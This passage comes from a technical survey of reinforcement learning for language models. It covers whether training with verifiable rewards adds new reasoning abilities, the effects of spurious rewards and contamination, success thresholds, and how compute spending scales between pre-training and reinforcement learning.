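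Language models score the replies in the chat benchmarks (AlpacaEval 2, WildBench and Arena-Hard v2), and they may favour the same features as a reward model trained on preferences, such as length or better organisation. General-knowledge questions have right answers, so the smaller gain there is harder to explain by this overlap.

*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards reasoning without a judge of any kind. The model writes some reasoning for an ordinary question with a reference answer, and the reward is higher when the reasoning makes that answer more probable.

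The method depends on how it combines token probabilities. Suppose an answer has 19 easy tokens, each with a probability of 95%, and one hard token at 10%. Useful reasoning raises the hard token to 60% but lowers each easy one to 92%. The plain average falls because the 19 small losses total 0.57 and the gain is only 0.50. The researchers' best variant weights each token by −log p, where p is its probability without any reasoning. The hard token then has a weight of 2.3 and each easy one 0.05, so the reward rises.

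On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports a mean score over nine benchmarks of 56.2 for this variant, 50.8 for a plain average and 46.0 for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. (The nine scores it prints average 54.5, 48.8 and 43.3, but the ranking is the same.) Most of the gain came from reasoning tasks. The GSM8K score rose from 29.0 to 76.0, while TruthfulQA, PopQA (questions about facts) and IFEval each rose by less than one point. The baseline was also weak in mathematics. The 8B Tülu 3 model, trained from the same base on far more data, scored 84.3 on GSM8K before its training stage with verifiable rewards.

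The researchers present the method as a way to train on tasks such as creative writing, but none of the nine benchmarks tests open-ended writing. Such tasks also have many good answers, and reasoning that leads to a good answer other than the reference would receive a lower reward.

### From checked tasks to unchecked ones

Training on checked tasks improves performance on unchecked ones, but much less than training on the unchecked tasks directly, as the chat scores of R1 and of Lanchantin and colleagues' models showed. Language models judged both sets of chat results, so even the small gains from checked tasks could partly reflect a bias toward the style of reasoning models.

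A test by Pronesti and colleagues avoids some of this overlap. They trained models on multiple-choice medical questions, then had them write open-ended answers to 2,242 questions from Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset. Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the training, graded the answers against the rubrics. G3PO scored 48.1%, ordinary GRPO 45.4%, and training on process scores alone 19.1%. G3PO's advantage over GRPO on multiple-choice questions therefore carried over to written answers. But the paper gives no score for the untrained model, so the gain from training on checked questions is unknown. The 19.1% may reflect formatting problems more than poor medical knowledge, because that model had also failed to give readable answers in the multiple-choice tests, and the team marked any reply cut off before its answer section as empty.

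Writing proofs is closer to solving problems with final answers than conversation is to mathematics, but Shao, Luo and colleagues found that it still required new training. Their models could already solve contest problems with numerical answers, but they needed a grader that penalised gaps in the argument to learn to write rigorous proofs. Transfer from non-mathematical training to mathematics looks easier. Dash and colleagues' checklist training contained no mathematics, yet it raised MATH-500 by 2 to 3 points and AIME 2024 by about 4. Training with exact rules on the same prompts taught the target skill best but raised the two mathematics scores by only 0.2 and 1.2 points.

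## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to the base model

Dash and colleagues raised a model's mathematics scores by training it on requests that contained no mathematics, so the model probably already had some ability that its earlier scores did not reflect. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from such existing ability. Some hold that RLVR makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, while others hold that it also teaches the model to solve problems that were beyond it. If RLVR only improves reliability, the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve, and training mainly reduces the number of attempts a problem takes.

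Both sides of the debate over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes the base model more reliable argue mostly from pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. If training only improves reliability, the trained model should lead at one attempt and the base model should catch up as k grows. If training adds abilities, the trained model should keep part of its lead however large k becomes.

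### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all pre-trained without any fine-tuning, and versions of these models that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems, but on every benchmark the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning, although the starting models in those experiments had already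 been fine-tuned.

The team also ran its own training, during which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Sampling 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap between them. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Pass@k cannot fall at the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective, so this drop must have come from the training process.

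A distilled model provides a control. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by R1, and the resulting model scored clearly higher than its base model across the whole range of k. The test can therefore detect when training on a stronger model's solutions widens the range of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. Their evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical answers. This evidence is thin because it comes from two AIME problems with 16 answers each, and because an average over tokens hides rare but decisive choices. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of 1% under the base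 model raises the perplexity by less than half a percent.

### Guessed answers

Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a solution, and luck matters more as k grows. A model that guessed evenly among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would get 23% of the problems right within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Real models do not guess evenly, but the more varied a model's guesses are, the more likely one is to be right by chance. This favours base models, whose answers vary more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts by a base model and 8.0 in 16 by its trained version.

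Yue and colleagues checked whether rare successes were guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The figure for the trained model was 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one attempt with correct reasoning for five of the six problems that could be judged, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore does not explain most of the rare successes they read, though few of these came from AIME, the harder benchmark.

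Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter measure that also considers whether the reasoning is correct, and they reach a more favourable view of RLVR. The programming results are the best answer to this objection, because the base models caught up there too, and passing a full set of unit tests by luck is nearly impossible.

### ProRL and the effect of longer training

Another reply was that the reinforcement learning had been too brief and had covered too narrow a range of tasks. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, trained for much longer, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning by distillation from R1. The team used GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference policy. They concluded that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, especially in areas where the starting model is weak.

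*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the ProRL paper, compared two ProRL checkpoints with the starting model. For each question, it recorded whether each model produced at least one verified success in 1,024 to 16,384 attempts, depending on the test.

The later ProRL checkpoint solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. The training still made a large practical difference. On a hard graph-colouring task, the starting model was right 12% of the time and the earlier ProRL checkpoint 96%, although both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL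 scored 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the starting model rose from 4% to 40%.

Some of these changes must be due to chance. If both models solve a question once in 1,000 attempts on average and each gets 1,024 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the starting model solves it and an equal chance that only the trained model does. Chance produces gains and losses in equal numbers, so it cannot explain a ratio of 48 to 175. The contest results are less reliable. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and the earlier ProRL checkpoint solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Random guessing would solve practically every problem on the contest with that many attempts.

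Longer training can also reverse earlier gains in coverage. Wu and colleagues report that coverage of AIME 2025 and Minerva rose at intermediate checkpoints and then fell below its starting level. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. When the researchers restricted updates to groups of problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This suggests that continued training on problems the model already solves causes part of the loss. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) likewise treats shrinkage and expansion as two stages of one process.

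### Random rewards, contamination and chance

Several early claims about RLVR rested on tests of Qwen models on a few mathematics benchmarks. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on these claims by training Qwen models with rewards unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Even random rewards raised the models' scores, as they did in the VeriLogic experiments on logic questions.

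Random rewards cannot teach a model which answers are right, because the expected policy gradient is zero when the reward is independent of the answer. Any systematic change must come from another part of the training, such as clipping, and it helps only if it happens to favour something useful that the model already does. A higher score after RLVR is weak evidence that the model learned from the verifier unless a run with random rewards scores lower.

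*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposed that Qwen models gained so much because of contamination. They appeared to have seen problems from popular benchmarks in pre-training, so almost any training that helped them recall these problems could raise their scores. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady improvement but random rewards did not. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reported that scores on small benchmarks can change considerably with the random seed and other evaluation details.

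Zhang and colleagues took several of these precautions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pre-trained model without fine-tuning, after removing duplicates of AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from the training set, and chose the checkpoint by its score on separate validation problems. Across 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each, GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Repeated evaluations of the base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%, so chance cannot account for the gain. On AIME 2025, the newest contest in the set, pass@1 rose from 9.8% to 22.9%. The team could not remove problems that Qwen3 may have seen in pre-training, but the gain was not confined to the older contests.

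The base model also still catches up at large k under these controls. In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues' trained model led the base model by more than eight points from one attempt to 64, but at 256 attempts it scored 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Contamination could raise a base model's pass@k in mathematics, but it less obviously explains the same pattern on new programming problems. Differences of two or three points between methods on a single AIME paper do not hold up under these controls, and a gain on MATH-500 alone does not prove that a Qwen model learned from correct rewards.

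### Which tokens and features carry the gain

*Power sampling* makes a model favour the answers it already considers likely, without any training, by drawing answers in proportion to a power of their probability. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. If RLVR only sharpened the model's existing preferences in this way, power sampling could produce the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B-Base, it recovered 18% of the reinforcement learning gain on MATH-500 and gave no consistent gain on AIME. Their sampler is approximate, and on AIME it nearly doubled the share of attempts that ended without an answer, but the result still counts against the simplest account of sharpening. Reinforcement learning favours answers that pass the check, and on hard problems these are often not the ones the base model considers most likely.

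The team then combined the two models. At each position, it compared their *greedy* tokens, the tokens to which each model assigned the highest probability. It used the trained model's token where these differed, which was at about 4% of positions, and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

| Method (120 AIME problems) | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, answer starts with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
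| The same, with the base model's own greedy token where the two differ | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Trained model's token where the two differ | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| Base model, "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |

The trained model's tokens recovered 90.5% of its gain in pass@1, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. Forcing the trained model's usual first word, "Alright", recovered 35% alone. That figure is uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I", also a usual opening for the trained model, gave only 11.6%, or 17% of the gain, and repeated runs of the base model differ by up to two points.

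The replacements made up 4% of the tokens, which is a lot in a long answer, although the paper's subtitle calls them "a few decisions". The 38 correct answers that the team examined in detail contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text, or about 240 per answer. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Under 3% were the prefix "Re" or words that open an answer or mark a pause, such as "Alright" and "Wait", and inserting such words by rule made the base model much worse. Each replacement also affects what the base model writes next, and the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning, but it needed the trained model to guide it throughout.

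With 256 attempts, the combination also solved more problems than the trained model, 67.5% against 61.4% (95% interval for the difference, 0.8 to 11 points). Its lead over the base model was about as large, but the interval includes zero. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, reached 61.5%. Results with Qwen3-8B were similar. The trained model's useful choices can therefore be at least partly separated from its loss of variety. The combined method has to run both models for every token, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for deployment.

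In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model changes internally, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that separates the model's internal activity into features, many of which a person can interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and on its checkpoints during GRPO, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic signs, mathematical typesetting and breaks between steps, while features tied to the content of the problem became weaker.

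Adding the strengthened features to the starting model's activity, without training it, raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. According to the abstract, this recovered about 80% of the gain from training, but these scores imply more than 100%. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored, so most of the gain from the short run came from putting answers where the grader could find them. A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy with format ignored from 30.0% to 40.8%, which is better evidence of improved reasoning.

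The study also examined 29 GSM8K problems that another small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. An average attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time, so the problems were not hard for it. The result shows how RLVR corrects near misses but has little bearing on problems with a success rate close to zero.

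### How often a run must see a success

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so a rare method has to succeed during training before the model can learn it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many such successes a training run needs. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games, which let them control how often the models had seen the right action.

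In the games, a key normally opens a locked chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, the key never works, and the player must use another tool, such as a hammer. The player can't tell from a single failure whether the lock has changed. If 5% of locks have changed, one failure raises the probability of a changed lock to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%, which makes the hammer the better choice. After two failures, the pre-trained models chose the hammer 56% of the time, as they had learned to do from their training games. Reinforcement learning raised this to 77%. After one failure, when trying the key again is still better, reinforcement learning lowered the use of the hammer from 22% to 10%.

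The researchers then made timely switching rare in the pre-training games. Most reinforcement learning runs now learned either everything or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine pairs of obstacles and tools, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. What predicted the outcome was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched tools at the right time and won:

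$$M = \sum_i \big[1 - (1 - q_i)^N\big],$$

where N is the group size, q_i is the chance that one attempt by the base model in group i succeeds in this way, and the sum runs over all groups in the run. About 35 such groups gave even odds of learning the action. With 10 the odds were about one in ten, and with 80 about nine in ten.

The count explains why larger groups can waste attempts. If q is 2%, a run needs about 450 groups of four, or 1,800 attempts, to average 35 groups with at least one success. It needs about 3,100 attempts with groups of 64 and about 9,000 with groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little. In one experiment that held the total number of attempts fixed, nine of ten runs learned the action with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. When the model was shown the same 400 problems eight times, all ten runs with groups of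 256 learned it.

Whether reinforcement learning can teach a rare action also depends on the training budget. When only one in 232 of the relevant pre-training decisions showed a switch to the alternative tool, no run learned to switch at the normal budget, and training made switching rarer. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted from the count. One run also learned to switch at an obstacle where it had never tried the alternative tool during reinforcement learning, because it had learned the general rule from other obstacles.

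The figure of 35 successful groups is specific to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate required two to three times as many, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. OLMo-3-7B, a real pre-trained model, could not play whole games reliably enough to be used in the experiment. Runs in other settings should also have a threshold, near which two runs can end very differently. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning cannot teach a skill.

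### Combined skills, search agents and teachers

A new skill may be a combination of old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented functions one at a time, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of them. The model learned to work out combinations it had not seen. Because the functions were invented, it could not have memorised the answers in pre-training. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model a general way of combining skills when it already has each of them.

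Agents that use tools also have to combine steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies "bridge questions", such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director before it can search for the nationality. The paper extends pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use the tool up to T times. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts don't make up for the missing second search, unless the model already knows one of the two answers.

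Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned, with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it with up to 64 attempts of five searches each. On 100 bridge questions, the trained agent solved five that the starting agent never solved and failed on one that the starting agent had solved. On questions that needed two independent searches, it also gained five and lost one. On mathematics without tools, it gained three and lost three. Supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same 200 questions gained three bridge questions and lost seven.

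These numbers are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance 22% of the time. Combining the two types of search question gives ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The trained agent did slightly worse than the starting agent on bridge questions with a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). It also tried more varied sequences of searches, which may explain part of its advantage at 64 attempts.

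Zhai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning teaches new capabilities here, but they attribute the gain to the agent becoming more likely to use strategies it already had before training. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't prove that an agent can't solve it, because an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 64 times in a row more than half the time.

Training on a teacher's solutions can help with problems where the model's own attempts all fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. On average across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points,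 while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can expand the set of problems a model solves, but it does not show that reinforcement learning alone can do so, because a teacher supplied part of the reasoning.

The size of the gain is doubtful because the starting scores are so low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 in one attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the version without any fine-tuning. The evaluation probably understated the models' ability, perhaps because of the answer format or a length limit, and the training may have removed that obstacle instead of adding ability. The average for ordinary RLVR also combines opposite results. RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

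### Facts and the meaning of "new"

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. In the strictest sense, then, training cannot add a solution that the model could not already produce, since even an untrained network could write a correct proof by luck. A useful definition of "new" has to specify a number of attempts. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) accordingly treats a failure in K attempts as an observation about that search, not as a measure of what the model can do. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million attempts to one in two, Yue and colleagues could call this better sampling and the ProRL team could call it a new ability, while agreeing on every measurement.

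The balance of gains and losses differs between experiments. The next table counts the problems that only the trained model solved and those that only the starting model solved. For Cai and colleagues, the number lost is calculated from their totals before and after training.

| Training and test | Attempts per problem | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, later checkpoint, mathematics | 4,096 or 8,192 | 9 | 62 |
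| ProRL, later checkpoint, other tasks | 1,024 to 16,384 | 39 | 113 |
| RLVR on OLMo-2 1B, mathematics | 256 | 83 | 104 |
| GRPO search agent, bridge questions | 64 | 5 | 1 |
| Curriculum with a teacher, five models, mathematics | 256 | 226 | 38 |

The base model's starting success rate accounts for much of the variation in results. When a model already succeeds in a fair share of its attempts, RLVR makes it more reliable, and the base model can match the trained model if given more attempts. This describes most of the mathematics results. When successes are rare, the outcome depends on how many occur during training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found, in runs with three random seeds, that models trained with GRPO easily lost the ability to solve problems that the base model solved only through repeated sampling. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' small models also lost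 rare actions when the budget was too small, but learned them when it was larger. When no attempt succeeds, the model needs help from a teacher or from related problems it can solve.

The task determines how much a model has left to learn. A model that already solves nearly every test problem within a few thousand attempts can gain few and lose many, which partly explains why ProRL lost more mathematics problems than it gained. The much weaker OLMo-2 gained far more problems, though it still lost more than it gained. Reinforcement learning without a teacher has produced its clearest gains on tasks such as puzzles, combined functions and chains of searches, which offer more unsolved problems whose separate steps the model can already perform.

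Studies still disagree about the effects of long training runs. ProRL predicts that more training on varied tasks will widen the range of problems a model can solve, while the question-by-question tests found net losses after such training. The models in these tests had at most 32 billion parameters, and the one trained longest had 1.5 billion, so the results do not settle what happens when a developer trains a much larger model for longer on many more kinds of task.

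## Measurements of how gains grow with training compute

OpenAI's plots for o1 had no numbers on their compute axes, so other developers could not use them to plan a run. Before training for weeks on thousands of GPUs, a developer wants to know how high the score can go and how much compute it takes to get close. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether developers can predict both from the early part of a run.

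### The ScaleRL curve

If R(C) is the share of attempts that are correct after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, the researchers' curve is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and the *ceiling* A is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. The *midpoint* C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and the *steepness* B determines how quickly the pass rate rises around that point.

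A run that starts at a pass rate of 0.20, with A = 0.61, B = 1 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours, would reach about 0.41 at 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.53 at 8,000 and 0.59 at 32,000. The first quadrupling of compute adds 12 percentage points, the second adds 6, and a third would add less than 2. With B = 2, the run would reach 0.59 at 8,000 GPU-hours.

Most of the experiments used a model with eight billion parameters that had already been trained on written-out reasoning. It then trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers from a public collection of about 53,000. The researchers held out 1,000 of these problems, and the model attempted each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because early scores often departed from the curve.

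In the largest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000, which levelled off near 0.65. This run had 3.5 times as many training steps as ProRL. The method also worked for Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, where a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

The forecast covered a smaller gain than the doubling of compute suggests. By the fitted values, the large run had made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000, so the second half could add about three points at most. The saturating curve correctly predicted that the run would flatten, and at what level. A power law fitted to the same first half gave a ceiling of 1.0. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that to 0.74, while the saturating curve's ceiling stayed at 0.645.

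The method also needs a stable training run. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues generally saw instability once 10–15% of answers were cut off.

### Choices that raised the ceiling

The researchers first changed one component at a time in a baseline similar to GRPO, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They reduced the numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer by computing the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

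Changing the loss also raised the ceiling by a large margin. The baseline used the loss of DAPO, which clips probability ratios as PPO does but allows more room for increases than for decreases. The researchers replaced it with CISPO, a loss that the Chinese company MiniMax had used for its M1 model. For a group of attempts with T tokens in total, CISPO maximises the average of

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\, \epsilon_{\max})\big)\, A_i \,\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

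where ρ is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the sampler's, and A_i is the advantage of attempt i (not the ceiling). The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that the optimiser treats the weight in front as a fixed number. CISPO is thus the plain policy gradient with truncated importance sampling.

CISPO keeps tokens in the gradient that clipping would remove because their probability has changed a lot. Suppose a token in a correct answer had a probability of 1% when it was sampled and now has 1.4%. The ratio of 1.4 is above the limit of 1.26 that the researchers used for DAPO, so clipping removes the token, whereas CISPO keeps it with a weight of 1.4. Capping CISPO's weight at 4, 5 or 8 gave similar results, but changing the upper limit on the ratio changed DAPO's performance ceiling.

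Other choices mostly affected speed. Three ways of normalising advantages performed about equally well. Sending new weights to the sampler while it was still generating answers reached a similar ceiling with much less compute than alternating between sampling and training.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe they call ScaleRL, then varied the scale of the run. These are some of the fitted values:

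| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens, not 14,000) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048, not 768) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings that differed by at most 0.015, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling but delayed the gains. If the standard run and the run with longer answers both start at 0.20, the fitted curves give 0.58 for the standard run and 0.40 for the other after 10,000 GPU-hours. The run with longer answers catches up only at about 40,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two at 10,000 GPU-hours would therefore choose the standard run, even though its ceiling is lower.

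The team also started from the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time all the ceilings lay within the margin of error. Returning to DAPO's loss mainly lowered the steepness, from 2.01 to 1.77, and removing the 32-bit calculation made little difference. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore applies to the baseline with DAPO's loss and may not occur with other recipes. CISPO and higher precision may both protect against the same numerical errors, which would explain why the 8B model needed only one of them. Llama 4 Scout, however, benefited from higher precision even with the rest of ScaleRL in place.

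The early ceilings are also somewhat uncertain. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its low fitted ceiling may reflect that instability more than a limit on what the method could learn.

### Power laws and straight lines

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied model size much more widely. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, and also varied the amount of data and how often they repeated it. Their curve describes L, the share of held-out problems that a model with N parameters gets wrong:

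$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) the rate of learning. With k = 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the errors, taking the error rate from 50% to 40% and then to 32%. Larger models learned faster, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. At small budgets the 32B model beat the 72B model because the same compute allowed it to train for more steps. The law fitted Llama 3 models equally well, and when the law's parameters were fitted on models up to 32B, it predicted the 72B model's results well.

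Tan and colleagues' law and ScaleRL's curve predict different end points for a long run. Under Tan and colleagues' law, the error rate of any one model falls towards zero, so the implied ceiling is 100%. The saturation they report concerns the benefit of using a larger model. Khatri and colleagues tried a power law on their longest run that also implied a ceiling of 100%, and the results did not match that prediction. Tan and colleagues say their law holds during the rapid rise in performance, where the two curves can look alike.

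Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how much the choice of curve matters. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps and fitted both the ScaleRL curve, which levels off, and a straight line, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the ScaleRL curve predicted. A close fit to the early part of a run therefore can't show whether performance is near a ceiling.

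*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), is sometimes relevant to this debate but does not concern language models. The researchers trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, varying model size, batch size, learning rate and total compute. They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, by comparing the scores of pairs of agents on the same game levels. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute, so an agent trained with ten times the compute of another would win about four comparisons in five.

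An Elo rating has no upper limit, so a straight line is a more natural choice here than for a pass rate. The line still overestimated the largest agents' ratings by about 80 points in both games. The same kind of line fitted to average game scores extrapolated much worse, so how predictable progress looks depends partly on the unit of measurement.

In Craftax, a smaller model also overtook a larger one over one range of compute before falling behind again, a reversal that a smooth law would not capture. In that range, the agents were learning to enter a dungeon and giving up fighting, which was an easier source of reward. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing one skill with another required little extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from training on more of the game for the same compute. They doubt that a single law can hold for every environment. Khatri and colleagues' smooth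 curves come from mathematics problems and a mixture of mathematics and code, which may be unusually regular.

### Spending on reinforcement learning and pre-training

Developers must choose between more reinforcement learning and a better base model, and a scaling curve for one model is not enough to decide. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess models small enough to train in many combinations. They pre-trained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles with known solutions.

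Measured by pass@1, a small compute budget was best spent almost entirely on pre-training, because reinforcement learning improved weak models only slightly. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Measured by pass@16, further pre-training was often the better use of compute. Longer pre-training also made later reinforcement learning more effective, both in chess and in a test on mathematics with a one-billion-parameter language model.

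Commercial developers have shifted their spending much further. The next table uses GPU-hours that Lambert compiled from the developers' reports and announcements.

| Model | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | RL ÷ pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam, Reflection AI (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
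| Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 (estimate) |

Reflection reported using 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks of pre-training, then about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning, with over 100 million attempts. The split in compute between the two stages is much less certain for Inkling 2 Small, because Thinking Machines reported that pre-training took less than three days but not how many GPUs it used. Lambert assumed about 1,500. If the company used 6,000, the two stages took about the same number of GPU-hours.

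A wider estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, covers all computing at Anthropic and OpenAI. In this estimate, pre-training's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%.

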